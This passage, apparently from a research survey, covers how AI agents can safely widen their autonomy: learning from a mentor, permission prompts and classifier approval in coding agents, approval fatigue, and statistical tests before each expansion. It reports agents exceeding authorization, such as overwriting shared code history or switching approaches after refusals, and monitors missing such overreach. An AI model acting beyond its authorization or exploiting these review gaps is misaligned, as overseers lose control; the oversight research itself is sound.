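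A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are also *smooth*, meaning that no set of situations comes up more than 1/σ times as often as it would under some fixed distribution. If σ = 0.1, slopes that make up 1 percent of that distribution can come up at most 10 percent of the time. Without this condition, an adversary could keep presenting slopes halfway between the steepest where the mentor drove on and the gentlest where the mentor turned back, and the agent could be wrong every time.

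The alternative is to require a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the largest number of mistakes that such an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The situations can then come in any order. This condition is harder to meet, and even the class of slope limits does not meet it.

Both versions assume that the mentor follows one fixed policy and reports it correctly whenever the agent asks. People don't always do this.

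### The algorithm, line by line

In the follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues give a general recipe. It takes any learning algorithm that works well when mistakes are harmless, called the default here, and adds a test for unfamiliar situations. The operator chooses a distance ε. The agent keeps a list, empty at first, of the unfamiliar situations it has asked about and what the mentor did in each. At every step, it does the following:

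1. It observes the current situation, s.
2. It assembles the default's training record. This contains the past situations, the actions the default proposed and the mentor's answers to questions that the default itself requested.
3. It runs the default, which proposes an action a and decides at random whether to request an answer for training.
4. It searches its list for situations where the mentor chose a, and finds the one nearest to s.
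5. If that situation is more than ε away, or if there is none, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor shows and adds the answer to the list.
6. Otherwise, it takes action a. If the default requested an answer, the agent also asks the mentor, but it uses the answer only for training.

The fourth step counts only answers that support the proposed action. Suppose the campus robot is at a kerb, ε is 0.01 and the default proposes crossing. The mentor once chose to wait in a situation only 0.001 away, but the nearest situation where they chose to cross is 0.3 away. The robot asks the mentor because the closer answer doesn't support crossing and the one that does is farther away than ε.

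In the last step, the agent takes the default's action even if the mentor has just shown a different one. The proof counts this as a mistake and still holds.

The paper suggests a weighted vote for the default. The agent starts with a finite set of policies that approximates the known class and gives them equal weights. It picks each action with a probability equal to the combined weight of the policies that select it. After each training answer, it multiplies the weight of every policy whose action differed from the mentor's by 1/e, or about 0.37, and then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. Policies that resemble the mentor's soon have nearly all the weight. This version is for two actions. If there are more, the agent can run a separate copy for each action to predict whether the mentor would choose it.

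### Why the total risk shrinks

The default limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the familiarity test limits how bad each one can be. If the agent takes action a without following the mentor, the mentor has already chosen a in some situation within ε of the current one. By local generalization, the payoff of a is at most Lε below that of the mentor's choice in the current situation. With R mistakes, the total extra risk is at most L·ε·R.

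The main theorem sets ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The default requests T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) training answers on average. For a one-dimensional situation, with L and the VC dimension both equal to 1 and the remaining constants ignored, the numbers are:

| Steps | Questions | Share of steps | ε | Mistakes | Total extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
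| 1 million | 32,000 | 3.2% | 0.001 | 330 | 0.33 |
| 1 billion | 5.6 million | 0.56% | 0.00003 | 2,800 | 0.09 |
| 1 trillion | 1 billion | 0.1% | 0.000001 | 21,000 | 0.02 |

In a longer run, the agent makes more mistakes, but each is so much less dangerous that the total risk falls. The agent also asks the mentor on a smaller share of steps. But the risk falls slowly. A bound of 0.33 over a million steps would do little to reassure a hospital, and including the ignored constants could make it larger.

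### How the number of questions grows

The familiarity test and the training requests both produce questions. The test produces at most about 1/ε^n questions, multiplied by the number of actions and by a factor for how widely the situations spread, because that many answers cover the space at spacing ε. With the chosen ε, 1/ε^n is T^(n/(n+1)), or 1,000 questions for a million steps in one dimension. The training requests account for most of the 32,000 questions, so the total grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

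| Dimensions, n | Questions in a million steps | Questions in a billion steps | First paper's algorithm, million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 (3.2%) | 5.6 million (0.56%) | 100,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 (10%) | 32 million (3.2%) | 251,000 |
| 10 | 534,000 (53%) | 390 million (39%) | 720,000 |

These figures also ignore constants. In ten dimensions, over a million steps, the agent asks on more than half of them. The familiarity test is loose there, with ε at 0.28, so the agent treats quite different situations as similar. A real robot with a camera takes in far more than ten numbers at once. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that when n is large, the number of questions grows barely more slowly than T.

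These are all upper bounds for particular algorithms, so faster ones may exist. The last column, from an early version of the first paper by Plaut and colleagues, shows how much a better algorithm and analysis can lower the bounds. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule out faster algorithms either, because it concerns mentors whose policies can be arbitrarily complicated. Recorded examples could also help considerably, since without them the agent starts with no knowledge and has to cover the whole space with its own questions.

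Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Building the finite set of policies takes a lot of computation, and the agent must observe its situation completely and measure distances perfectly. If the agent wrongly judges a situation to be familiar, it won't ask, and the limit of Lε on the loss from a mistake no longer applies.

### When actions change what comes next

The first paper measured only whether the agent avoided catastrophe, so a robot could score perfectly by staying in its garage. The follow-up also requires high reward, in environments where actions have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent. It measures regret as the gap in total reward between the agent and a mentor who starts from the same point.

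The algorithm stays the same. Plaut and colleagues split its regret into two parts by imagining that the mentor takes over in each situation the agent reaches.

- The agent may be in worse situations than the mentor would be.
- It may choose worse actions in the situations it reaches.

For the first part, local generalization has to apply to the environment's dynamics. If the agent uses the mentor's advice from a similar situation, the probabilities of what happens next may differ from those under fresh advice by at most L times the distance between the two situations. The chance that the agent's path has diverged from the mentor's is at most the sum of these differences, which the earlier argument bounds by some B. Even if the paths diverge into a trap, the agent loses at most 1 unit of reward per step, so the expected loss from divergence over the run is at most T·B. If rewards satisfy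 the same similarity condition, worse actions add at most B, for a total of (T + 1)·B.

B shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), up to a logarithmic factor, so total regret grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), the same rate as the number of questions. The average loss per step therefore goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward while becoming self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded environment with irreversible errors and no resets. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only environments with finitely many states, where an agent with enough time could ask about each one.

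### When nobody is there to ask

A mentor may be asleep or may answer too late. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has a safe fallback instead. At each step, the agent can abstain, which earns 0, or commit to running a policy it already has, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to be beneficial in one completely familiar situation, and the agent measures the unfamiliarity of any other situation by its distance from that one.

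The agent learns only by committing, since abstaining doesn't reveal what would have happened. One theorem shows that an agent that commits on its first step without checking can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite. Another shows that no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero if every situation is at distance T. Committing there might earn 1 or lose LT − 1, and the agent can't know which. If it ever commits, it risks a loss proportional to T in one step, but if it never does, it may forgo a total reward of T.

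Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm sets a trusted region of radius ln T around the familiar situation and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes. The agent commits in each cube until its average reward there, plus allowances for noise and for variation within the cube, falls below zero, and then always abstains in that cube.

Unlike SafeOpt, which tries a behavior only after showing that it is safe, this agent acts until the evidence shows harm, so it will make some harmful choices. The radius limits how harmful they can be. For a million steps, ln T is about 13.8, so if L = 1, a single commitment can lose at most about 14 times the largest possible gain. The region grows only with the planned length of the run, not in response to good results near its edge. Liaw and Plaut suggest that future algorithms could expand it around cubes that turn out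 well.

Regret is at most of order

(L + σ²)·T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(ln T)^(n+1) + T·P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ now measures the noise in the rewards. The second term is the price of abstaining outside the region. If the chance of a distance beyond r is e^(−r), only about one situation in a million falls outside. If it is 1/r, about 72,000 do. Both terms grow more slowly than T for any fixed distribution of situations, but the first is large in practice. For n = 1 and a million steps, with other constants ignored, it comes to about 1.9 million, which is more than the agent could lose by abstaining every time. The guarantee starts to be useful at around 100 million steps.

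Doing without a mentor also requires stronger assumptions. The agent has to see its rewards and know both L and the noise level, none of which an agent with a mentor needs. The rewards themselves must change smoothly, not just the quality of old advice. Situations must be independent draws from one distribution, so the agent's actions can't affect what it faces next. For example, a robot that drove into the lake would get a very bad score and then receive its next delivery as usual.

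## How reliable review is and how much one approval should cover

Real reviewers are less consistent than the mentor assumed in proofs about agents that ask for help. They get tired, skim, and approve requests without reading them. The best record of their behavior comes from coding agents, where a single approval can let an agent run one more command or thousands more.

### Prompts, rules and automated approval

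A coding agent can get permission to act in three main ways. With a *prompt*, it shows the user an action and waits for a yes or no. With an *allow-rule*, the user approves a pattern in advance and the agent runs any matching command without asking. With *automated approval*, a second AI model, the classifier, judges each action and blocks those that look dangerous. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which reviews 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, finds that the only alternative to frequent prompts is often an automated reviewer that users can barely control.

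Claude Code's version is called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains that edits inside the project folder go ahead unchecked, as do reads and searches. Most other actions go to the classifier, including any shell command that no narrow allow-rule covers. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. After a block, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode escalates to the user. Auto mode became the default on most plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) now lists it as the default on all of them.

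### What 1,053 testers caught

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the August change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, recruited by a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous.

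Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6 percent) refused the dangerous command they were shown, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as *approval fatigue*. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker to approve commands from the start, in which case tiredness explains only part of the drop.

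Suppose an agent proposes two dangerous additions to its trusted region, and a reviewer catches each with probability c. If the catches are independent, the chance that at least one addition gets through is 1 − c². That chance is 98 percent at the testers' rate and 21 percent at the classifier's. With ten dangerous proposals, the classifier would let at least one through 69 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of stopping all ten, a reviewer would need a 99.5 percent chance of catching each one.

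Independence is a strong assumption, since a reviewer who misses one deletion may miss the next for the same reason. In the extreme case, where a reviewer catches either both proposals or neither, the chances are 86 percent and 11 percent.

The experiment also shows that the two kinds of reviewer tend to miss the same commands. Testers caught about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent, barely more than the classifier alone.

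These rates may not hold in ordinary work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad approval. The dangerous commands were meant to be obvious, and the classifier may do worse on subtle ones. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant prompts don't produce safe behavior, but points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have run. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related security claims.

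Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task.

### Why reviewers do better in other studies

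Independent researchers have measured much higher catch rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 percent of the actions that overstepped the task.

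*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch unsafe agent requests that can look harmless on their own. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, through one of four interfaces. Those who used a conventional prompt caught 45 percent of the unsafe requests, compared with 76 percent for those whose screen showed the user's original restriction, the exact action and its combined effect with earlier steps.

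| Study | What the reviewer saw | Requests that were unsafe or unwanted | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An ordinary permission prompt | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan | A plain-language description | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The restriction, the action and the combined effect | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

With the better screen, reviewers took a median of 33 seconds per decision instead of 16, and they approved 86 percent of legitimate requests instead of 92. Most of the improvement in the catch rate came from giving reviewers more facts. A plain log of the same facts in time order raised the catch rate to 67.5 percent, and the remaining difference between the log and the better screen could be chance.

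The third column probably explains some of the gap between the studies, because people miss rare things more often than common ones. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of visual search experiments, describes miss rates that rise from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent just because targets become rarer. This happens mainly because people start to demand more evidence before they report a target. In the two independent studies, at least a third of the requests deserved a refusal. A user whose agent proposes something dangerous once a month will probably do worse than those participants did, even with the best screen.

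### One command or a whole rule

A user can approve either a single command or a rule with one click. Approving a command adds one action to the trusted region, while approving a rule adds everything that matches it, including commands nobody has seen yet. If each command has a one in a thousand chance of doing harm, a rule that matches 200 commands carries a risk of about 18 percent that at least one of them does harm, compared with 0.1 percent for a single command.

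Many rules match far more than that. A rule that lets the agent run Python permits any program the agent can write in that language. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5 percent allowed any command and another 43 percent allowed an interpreter such as Python. These could be shares of all active users or only of those with rules, so either about half or about a quarter of active users had in effect approved arbitrary code. Auto mode ignores such broad rules, but they apply again when the user leaves it.

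*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes "always allow" options as reducing fatigue while silently widening what the user trusts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

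Even approval of one exact command can cover more than the user expects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. Depending on a settings file in the project, it can remove only files that the computer can regenerate, or it can remove the source code and its history. A reviewer who reads only the command can't tell which it will do.

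The Caper system saves a snapshot, then runs each command in an isolated environment with no network access. A model compares what the command did with what the user asked for, and either keeps the result or restores the snapshot. On 102 tasks with harm hidden inside an ordinary tool, 7.8 percent ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3 percent under six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1 percent of the harmless versions of the same tasks. Restoring a snapshot can undo changes to files but not the sending of a message.

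Choosing between rules also requires knowing how much unnecessary permission each leaves open. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measure this by offering a permission system actions that the task doesn't need and recording which ones it would allow. They weight each action by its potential harm, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible payment. Suppose a task needs neither a balance check nor a payment to a stranger. A system that allows only the balance check leaves 1/28 of the weighted permission open, or about 4 percent, while one that allows only the payment leaves 96 percent open. Tight permissions don't always make an agent less useful. Two of the five systems they tested left almost the same amount open, but one had a task completion rate 37 percentage points higher than the other.

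Refusals, like approvals, can be narrow or broad. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach.

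### When the approver misreads consent

Automated approvers also have trouble with scope. For the March report, Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. Its classifier missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent then overwrites the history of the shared code, which the user never mentioned. The classifier treats the request as consent to this much larger action. An earlier approval of something similar can cause the same error.

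Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested auto mode on 128 requests with a clear purpose but an unclear scope or level of risk. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions it should have stopped. Some of these were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier, but even among the actions the classifier checked, it missed 70.3 percent of those it should have stopped. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict the 17 percent figure, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. The comparison suggests that an automated approver's reliability depends heavily on how precisely users say what they want.

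### Earned trust or declining attention

Users change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, when manual approval was still the default, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of their Claude Code sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5 to 9 percent.

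Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they oversee agents, from approving each step to watching the work as a whole and stepping in when something goes wrong. On this view, they have learned what the agent does well and can use their time better elsewhere. If they had simply stopped paying attention, we would expect them to interrupt less.

The other interpretation is that users pay less attention as they become familiar with the requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6 percent of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring because the requests all looked alike. The Decoder describes the rise in interruptions as slight. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more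 human input, and that the default settings pushed new users toward manual approval.

Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Neither reason shows that users were catching dangerous actions. An interruption also has to come in time to be useful, and it may not if the agent is deleting a database.

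Each reading is probably true of some people, or of the same person on some days. A long record of good work is some evidence that the agent is reliable at that kind of work, so it is reasonable to give it more freedom there. But a record of approvals is much weaker evidence if nobody read the requests. A system that turns repeated approvals into permanent permission can't distinguish these cases. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated clicks as a preference.

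### Fewer and better questions

The fall from 17 to 5 percent suggests that an agent should ask less often. Suppose a filter sends a reviewer only the most suspicious requests, so that the reviewer still catches 17 percent of the dangerous ones they see. If the filter misses three in ten dangerous requests, the overall catch rate is 0.7 × 17, or about 12 percent, which is more than double the 5 percent rate of a reviewer who has already answered 50 prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling attention as a limited budget, in which asking about everything can be less safe than asking about some things.

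Yan's experiment tested this idea, with discouraging results. In one group, a model approved eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants in this group blocked 53.9 percent of those seven, slightly less than the 59.6 percent blocked by people who saw all 18 requests. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause fatigue, so the filter may have had little room to help. Even so, participants approved nearly half of the unwanted actions it sent them.

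An agent can also ask for approval less often by grouping steps into a plan. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. People can judge a plan because it shows what the agent intends to do and why. However, they also reject plans because they would prefer a different design, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they notice more danger. Most commands are harmless, and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so a low rejection rate doesn't prove carelessness either.

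It seems sensible to have a person approve the plan, then ask again only when a step would have an effect that the plan didn't mention or that nobody can undo. A request to approve a batch should state the batch's combined effect, as in the invoice study. Putting twenty commands in one approval box would save clicks but make a dangerous command easier to overlook.

### Narrow rules that expire

An approval should cover no more than the reviewer could judge when giving it. An approval for a coding agent should therefore name the command, the folder and the expected effect. For an assistant that sends messages, it could name the recipient.

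Yan tested much broader rules by having a third group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. Participants chose "ask" for 81 percent of their rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40 percent of unwanted actions, less than people who had no rules. Every action involving private information in the simulated day was unwanted, so "never" would have been the right rule for that category, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as permission to write to one particular recipient after several approvals, but didn't test them.

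Expiry limits how long a mistaken approval can do damage. Claude Code's permanent approvals of shell commands have no such limit. An approval could instead lapse when the files that determine a command's effect change, when the task ends or when the agent gets access to a new system. Making every approval expire after a week would be worse, because the repeated, familiar prompts would add to reviewers' fatigue. The case for expiry rests on examples like the build command described by Wu and colleagues, who tested judging each command by its effects but did not test expiring permissions.

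### Seeded test cases

An operator can measure a reviewer's catch rate by occasionally inserting a harmless request that looks dangerous. The August study used this method once per tester. Airports use it routinely, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains. Their software projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage, then tells screeners whether they spotted the weapons. The results measure each screener's performance, and the extra images make threats seem less rare.

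Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether such cases improve detection of real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10 percent of the ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 trials with known targets and feedback to 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind that appeared more often in the added trials. Practicing on fake deletions may therefore not make a reviewer better at spotting a leaked password.

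The participants were students looking at letters, so the benefit may be larger or smaller for people who review agents. The seeded tests also add considerable work, since they made up one trial in six. Still, they can reveal a reviewer who approves everything, and operators can then narrow what that person's approval covers.

AI companies already test their automated reviewers in this way. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic reports that after it used some of the results to strengthen auto mode, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) finds no comparable public test of the people who review what such monitors flag. It proposes planting flaws throughout the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. An operator needs more planted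 cases when the next step requires a lower failure rate.

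## How much evidence to require before each step

Seeded cases test the reviewer, but operators can also test a new behavior itself by letting the agent perform it many times under supervision and counting the failures. Many behaviors can only be marked pass or fail, with no score for calculating a safety margin, so the decision to widen the trusted region becomes a statistical test. Such a test can pass an unsafe behavior or fail a safe one by chance.

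### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the campus robot's operators will add a road crossing to its region only if fewer than 1 in 1,000 crossings go wrong, for example by forcing a car to brake hard. If each crossing fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean crossings in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The operators want a crossing that fails 1 time in 1,000 to have at most a 5 percent chance of passing:

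0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2.

The robot therefore needs 2,995 clean crossings. A higher failure rate would make that many clean crossings in a row less likely, so the same number covers every higher rate. For small rates, the number needed is about 3 divided by the rate, so ruling out 1 failure in a million takes about 3 million clean runs. The count also assumes that supervisors notice every failure. If they notice only 17 percent, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands early in a session, the robot needs about 17,600 apparently clean runs.

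Passing the test gives the operators 95 percent statistical confidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that this means a record this clean would occur at most 5 percent of the time if the failure rate were above the limit. It does not mean that the crossing has a 95 percent probability of being safe, because that probability also depends on what the operators knew beforehand.

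The test often rejects safe behavior. A crossing that fails 1 time in 10,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 runs. The operators could allow one failure, but they would need to choose that version in advance and do about 4,740 runs. If they start with the zero-failure test and switch to the longer one only after seeing a failure, the second chance raises an unsafe crossing's probability of passing from 5 to about 7.6 percent.

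### Sharing the error allowance among steps

A region usually grows through many additions. If ten proposed additions are all slightly too dangerous and each has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. To keep the total at 5 percent, operators can limit each dangerous addition's chance of passing to 0.5 percent. With a failure limit of 1 in 1,000 runs, each addition then needs ln(0.005)/ln(0.999), or 5,296, clean runs.

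The allowance per step is ten times smaller, but the number of runs rises by only 77 percent because it depends on the logarithm of the allowance. With 100 steps, each step would need 7,598 runs. Operators who don't know how many steps there will be can allow 2.5 percent for the first step and halve the allowance for each step after that. The total never exceeds 5 percent, and each step needs about 693 more runs than the one before.

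| Allowance | Clean runs per step | Total for ten steps | Chance that an unsafe addition gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every step | 2,995 | 29,950 | Up to 40% |
| 5% shared equally | 5,296 | 52,960 | At most 5% |
| 5% shared by halving | 3,688 rising to 9,923 | About 68,000 | At most 5% |

However, stricter tests also reject more safe behavior. If every addition fails 1 time in 10,000, the chance that all ten pass with equal shares is only about 0.5 percent, because 52,960 runs would produce about five failures on average. To have an even chance of all ten passing, the failure rate would have to be no more than about 1 in 76,000. Operators who require zero failures at every step will therefore often stop an agent that is much safer than they asked for.

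### What the operators know beforehand

Good evidence from other sources can replace some of the test runs. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90 percent sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000." Many probability distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test. Under their formula, reaching a 95 percent probability that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 takes about 830 clean runs, or about 5,710 if the assessor is only 10 percent sure of the initial statement.

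To show that self-driving cars are as safe as the average American driver, the classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is already 90 percent sure the cars are a hundred times safer than people needs only 69 million, while one who is 10 percent sure needs 476 million. The prior belief might come from simulations or from checking a simple emergency braking system. If those checks were poor, 69 million miles is too few.

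### When clean runs count for less

All these calculations assume that runs are independent. If the robot makes its 2,995 crossings on one quiet Sunday, they share the same weather and empty road, and together they may provide little more evidence than one crossing. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculate that when an assessor has some doubt about independence, worst-case confidence rises at first as clean runs accumulate, but then falls and eventually approaches zero. It falls because an unsafe system that stays in easy conditions can also produce a very long clean record, and this explanation fits better as the record grows.

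*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds the same decline, except that confidence can eventually approach 100 percent if the record contains some failures. This is probably because scattered failures are evidence that the tests reached difficult conditions.

Records also need to show which kind of failure occurred. A safety monitor can fail by braking when there is no danger or by missing a real one. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who logs both simply as "failure" may conclude that more clean runs will restore 95 percent confidence after a single error. Under one set of starting beliefs, an assessor who analyzes the two kinds separately would find that no finite number of runs can restore it.

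A bigger problem is that each addition to the region changes the conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) studies a self-driving car that has driven safely through a city's winter and now faces summer. The assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit of further winter driving levels off. A robot that moves from quiet paths to busy roads would get even less credit for its past record, because its operators have no reason to think the roads are as safe.

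### Extending operation one period at a time

American and European rules require catastrophic aircraft failures to be extremely rare, and the usual numerical target is one per billion flight hours. Under the zero-failure rule, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, report that Western regulators therefore check that manufacturers followed good engineering practice rather than ask for statistical proof about design faults.

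An aircraft type may make more than 100 million flights over its lifetime, but flight tests before certification might include only 1,000. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests that when the type enters service, the evidence has to cover only the first six months or so and the few aircraft flying by then. If those months pass safely, they provide evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet.

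Bishop and colleagues work out how far each period can extend. Let P be the prior confidence that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. If it does have one, let u be the chance that it would have got through its operation so far without a mishap. The probability that it gets through a further period k times as long is

(P + (1 − P)·u^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)·u).

Because u is unknown, the method uses the value that makes the probability of no mishap smallest. With P = 0.9 and k = 5, that value is about 0.7, and the probability of no mishap is 94 percent. A more serious fault would probably have shown up already, and a milder one would probably stay hidden for longer.

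| Next period, relative to all operation so far | Prior confidence needed for a 95% chance of no mishap |
|---|---|
| One fifth as long | 50% |
| Equally long | 82% |
| Five times as long | 92% |
| A hundred times as long | 95% |

The periods measure total operation, so a growing fleet uses them up faster. In one example, the assessors have 80 percent prior confidence and accept a 10 percent risk of a mishap, which gives k = 3. After a month without a mishap with one vehicle, they can run three for the next month and nine for the month after. By then the fleet has completed 13 vehicle-months and may run for another 39, which nine vehicles will use up in 4.3 months.

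The accepted risk applies to each extension separately, so it adds up over a series of extensions. If the prior confidence was too high, the people who share the road with the early vehicles bear the consequences. A single mishap removes all confidence, because it proves the system has a fault. The method also assumes that the system and its use stay the same, so it is better suited to adding robots or hours of work than to adding new kinds of behavior, which need their own tests.

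### The 3+3 design for raising drug doses

Cancer researchers have long experience of deciding when to take the next step. In a phase I trial, which looks for a tolerable dose of a new drug, the usual method is the 3+3 design. *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials* describes how doctors start with three patients at a dose that animal studies or earlier use suggest is safe. The basic rule is:

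- If no patient suffers a serious side effect, the next three get a higher dose.
- If one does, three more get the same dose, and the doctors go up only if none of these three suffers one.
- If two or more do, the doctors stop going up.

If the true rate of serious side effects is p, the chance of going up is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

A dose that seriously harms 10 percent of patients has a 91 percent chance of passing. The chance is 49 percent for a dose that seriously harms 30 percent of patients, and 17 percent for one that seriously harms half. By the zero-failure rule, seeing no serious harm in three patients gives 95 percent confidence only that the rate of serious harm is below 63 percent.

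Doctors accept such weak evidence partly because raising doses too slowly leaves many seriously ill patients with too little of the drug to help them. Doctors are also looking for the highest dose that most patients tolerate, often one that causes serious side effects in 30 percent of patients, rather than trying to avoid side effects altogether.

The design isn't very good at finding that dose either. Suppose three doses have true rates of 10, 30 and 50 percent. The doctors stop at the lowest dose in 9 percent of trials, at the middle one in 46 percent and at the highest in 37 percent, and they go beyond all three in 8 percent. If they recommend the dose just below the one where they stopped, they choose the 30 percent dose in only 37 percent of trials.

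According to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*, there is "overwhelming consensus among statisticians and methodologists" that better designs than the 3+3 rule exist. Love, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials*, explain that the 3+3 rule bases each decision on patients at one dose and ignores everyone else. The main alternative, the continual reassessment method, fits a curve that relates dose to the rate of side effects. It updates the curve with every patient's results and suggests a dose for the next one. In simulations, designs of this kind choose the right dose more often and give fewer patients too much or too little. They do better because they assume a relationship between the doses, much as SafeOpt assumes that similar behaviors have similar safety scores.

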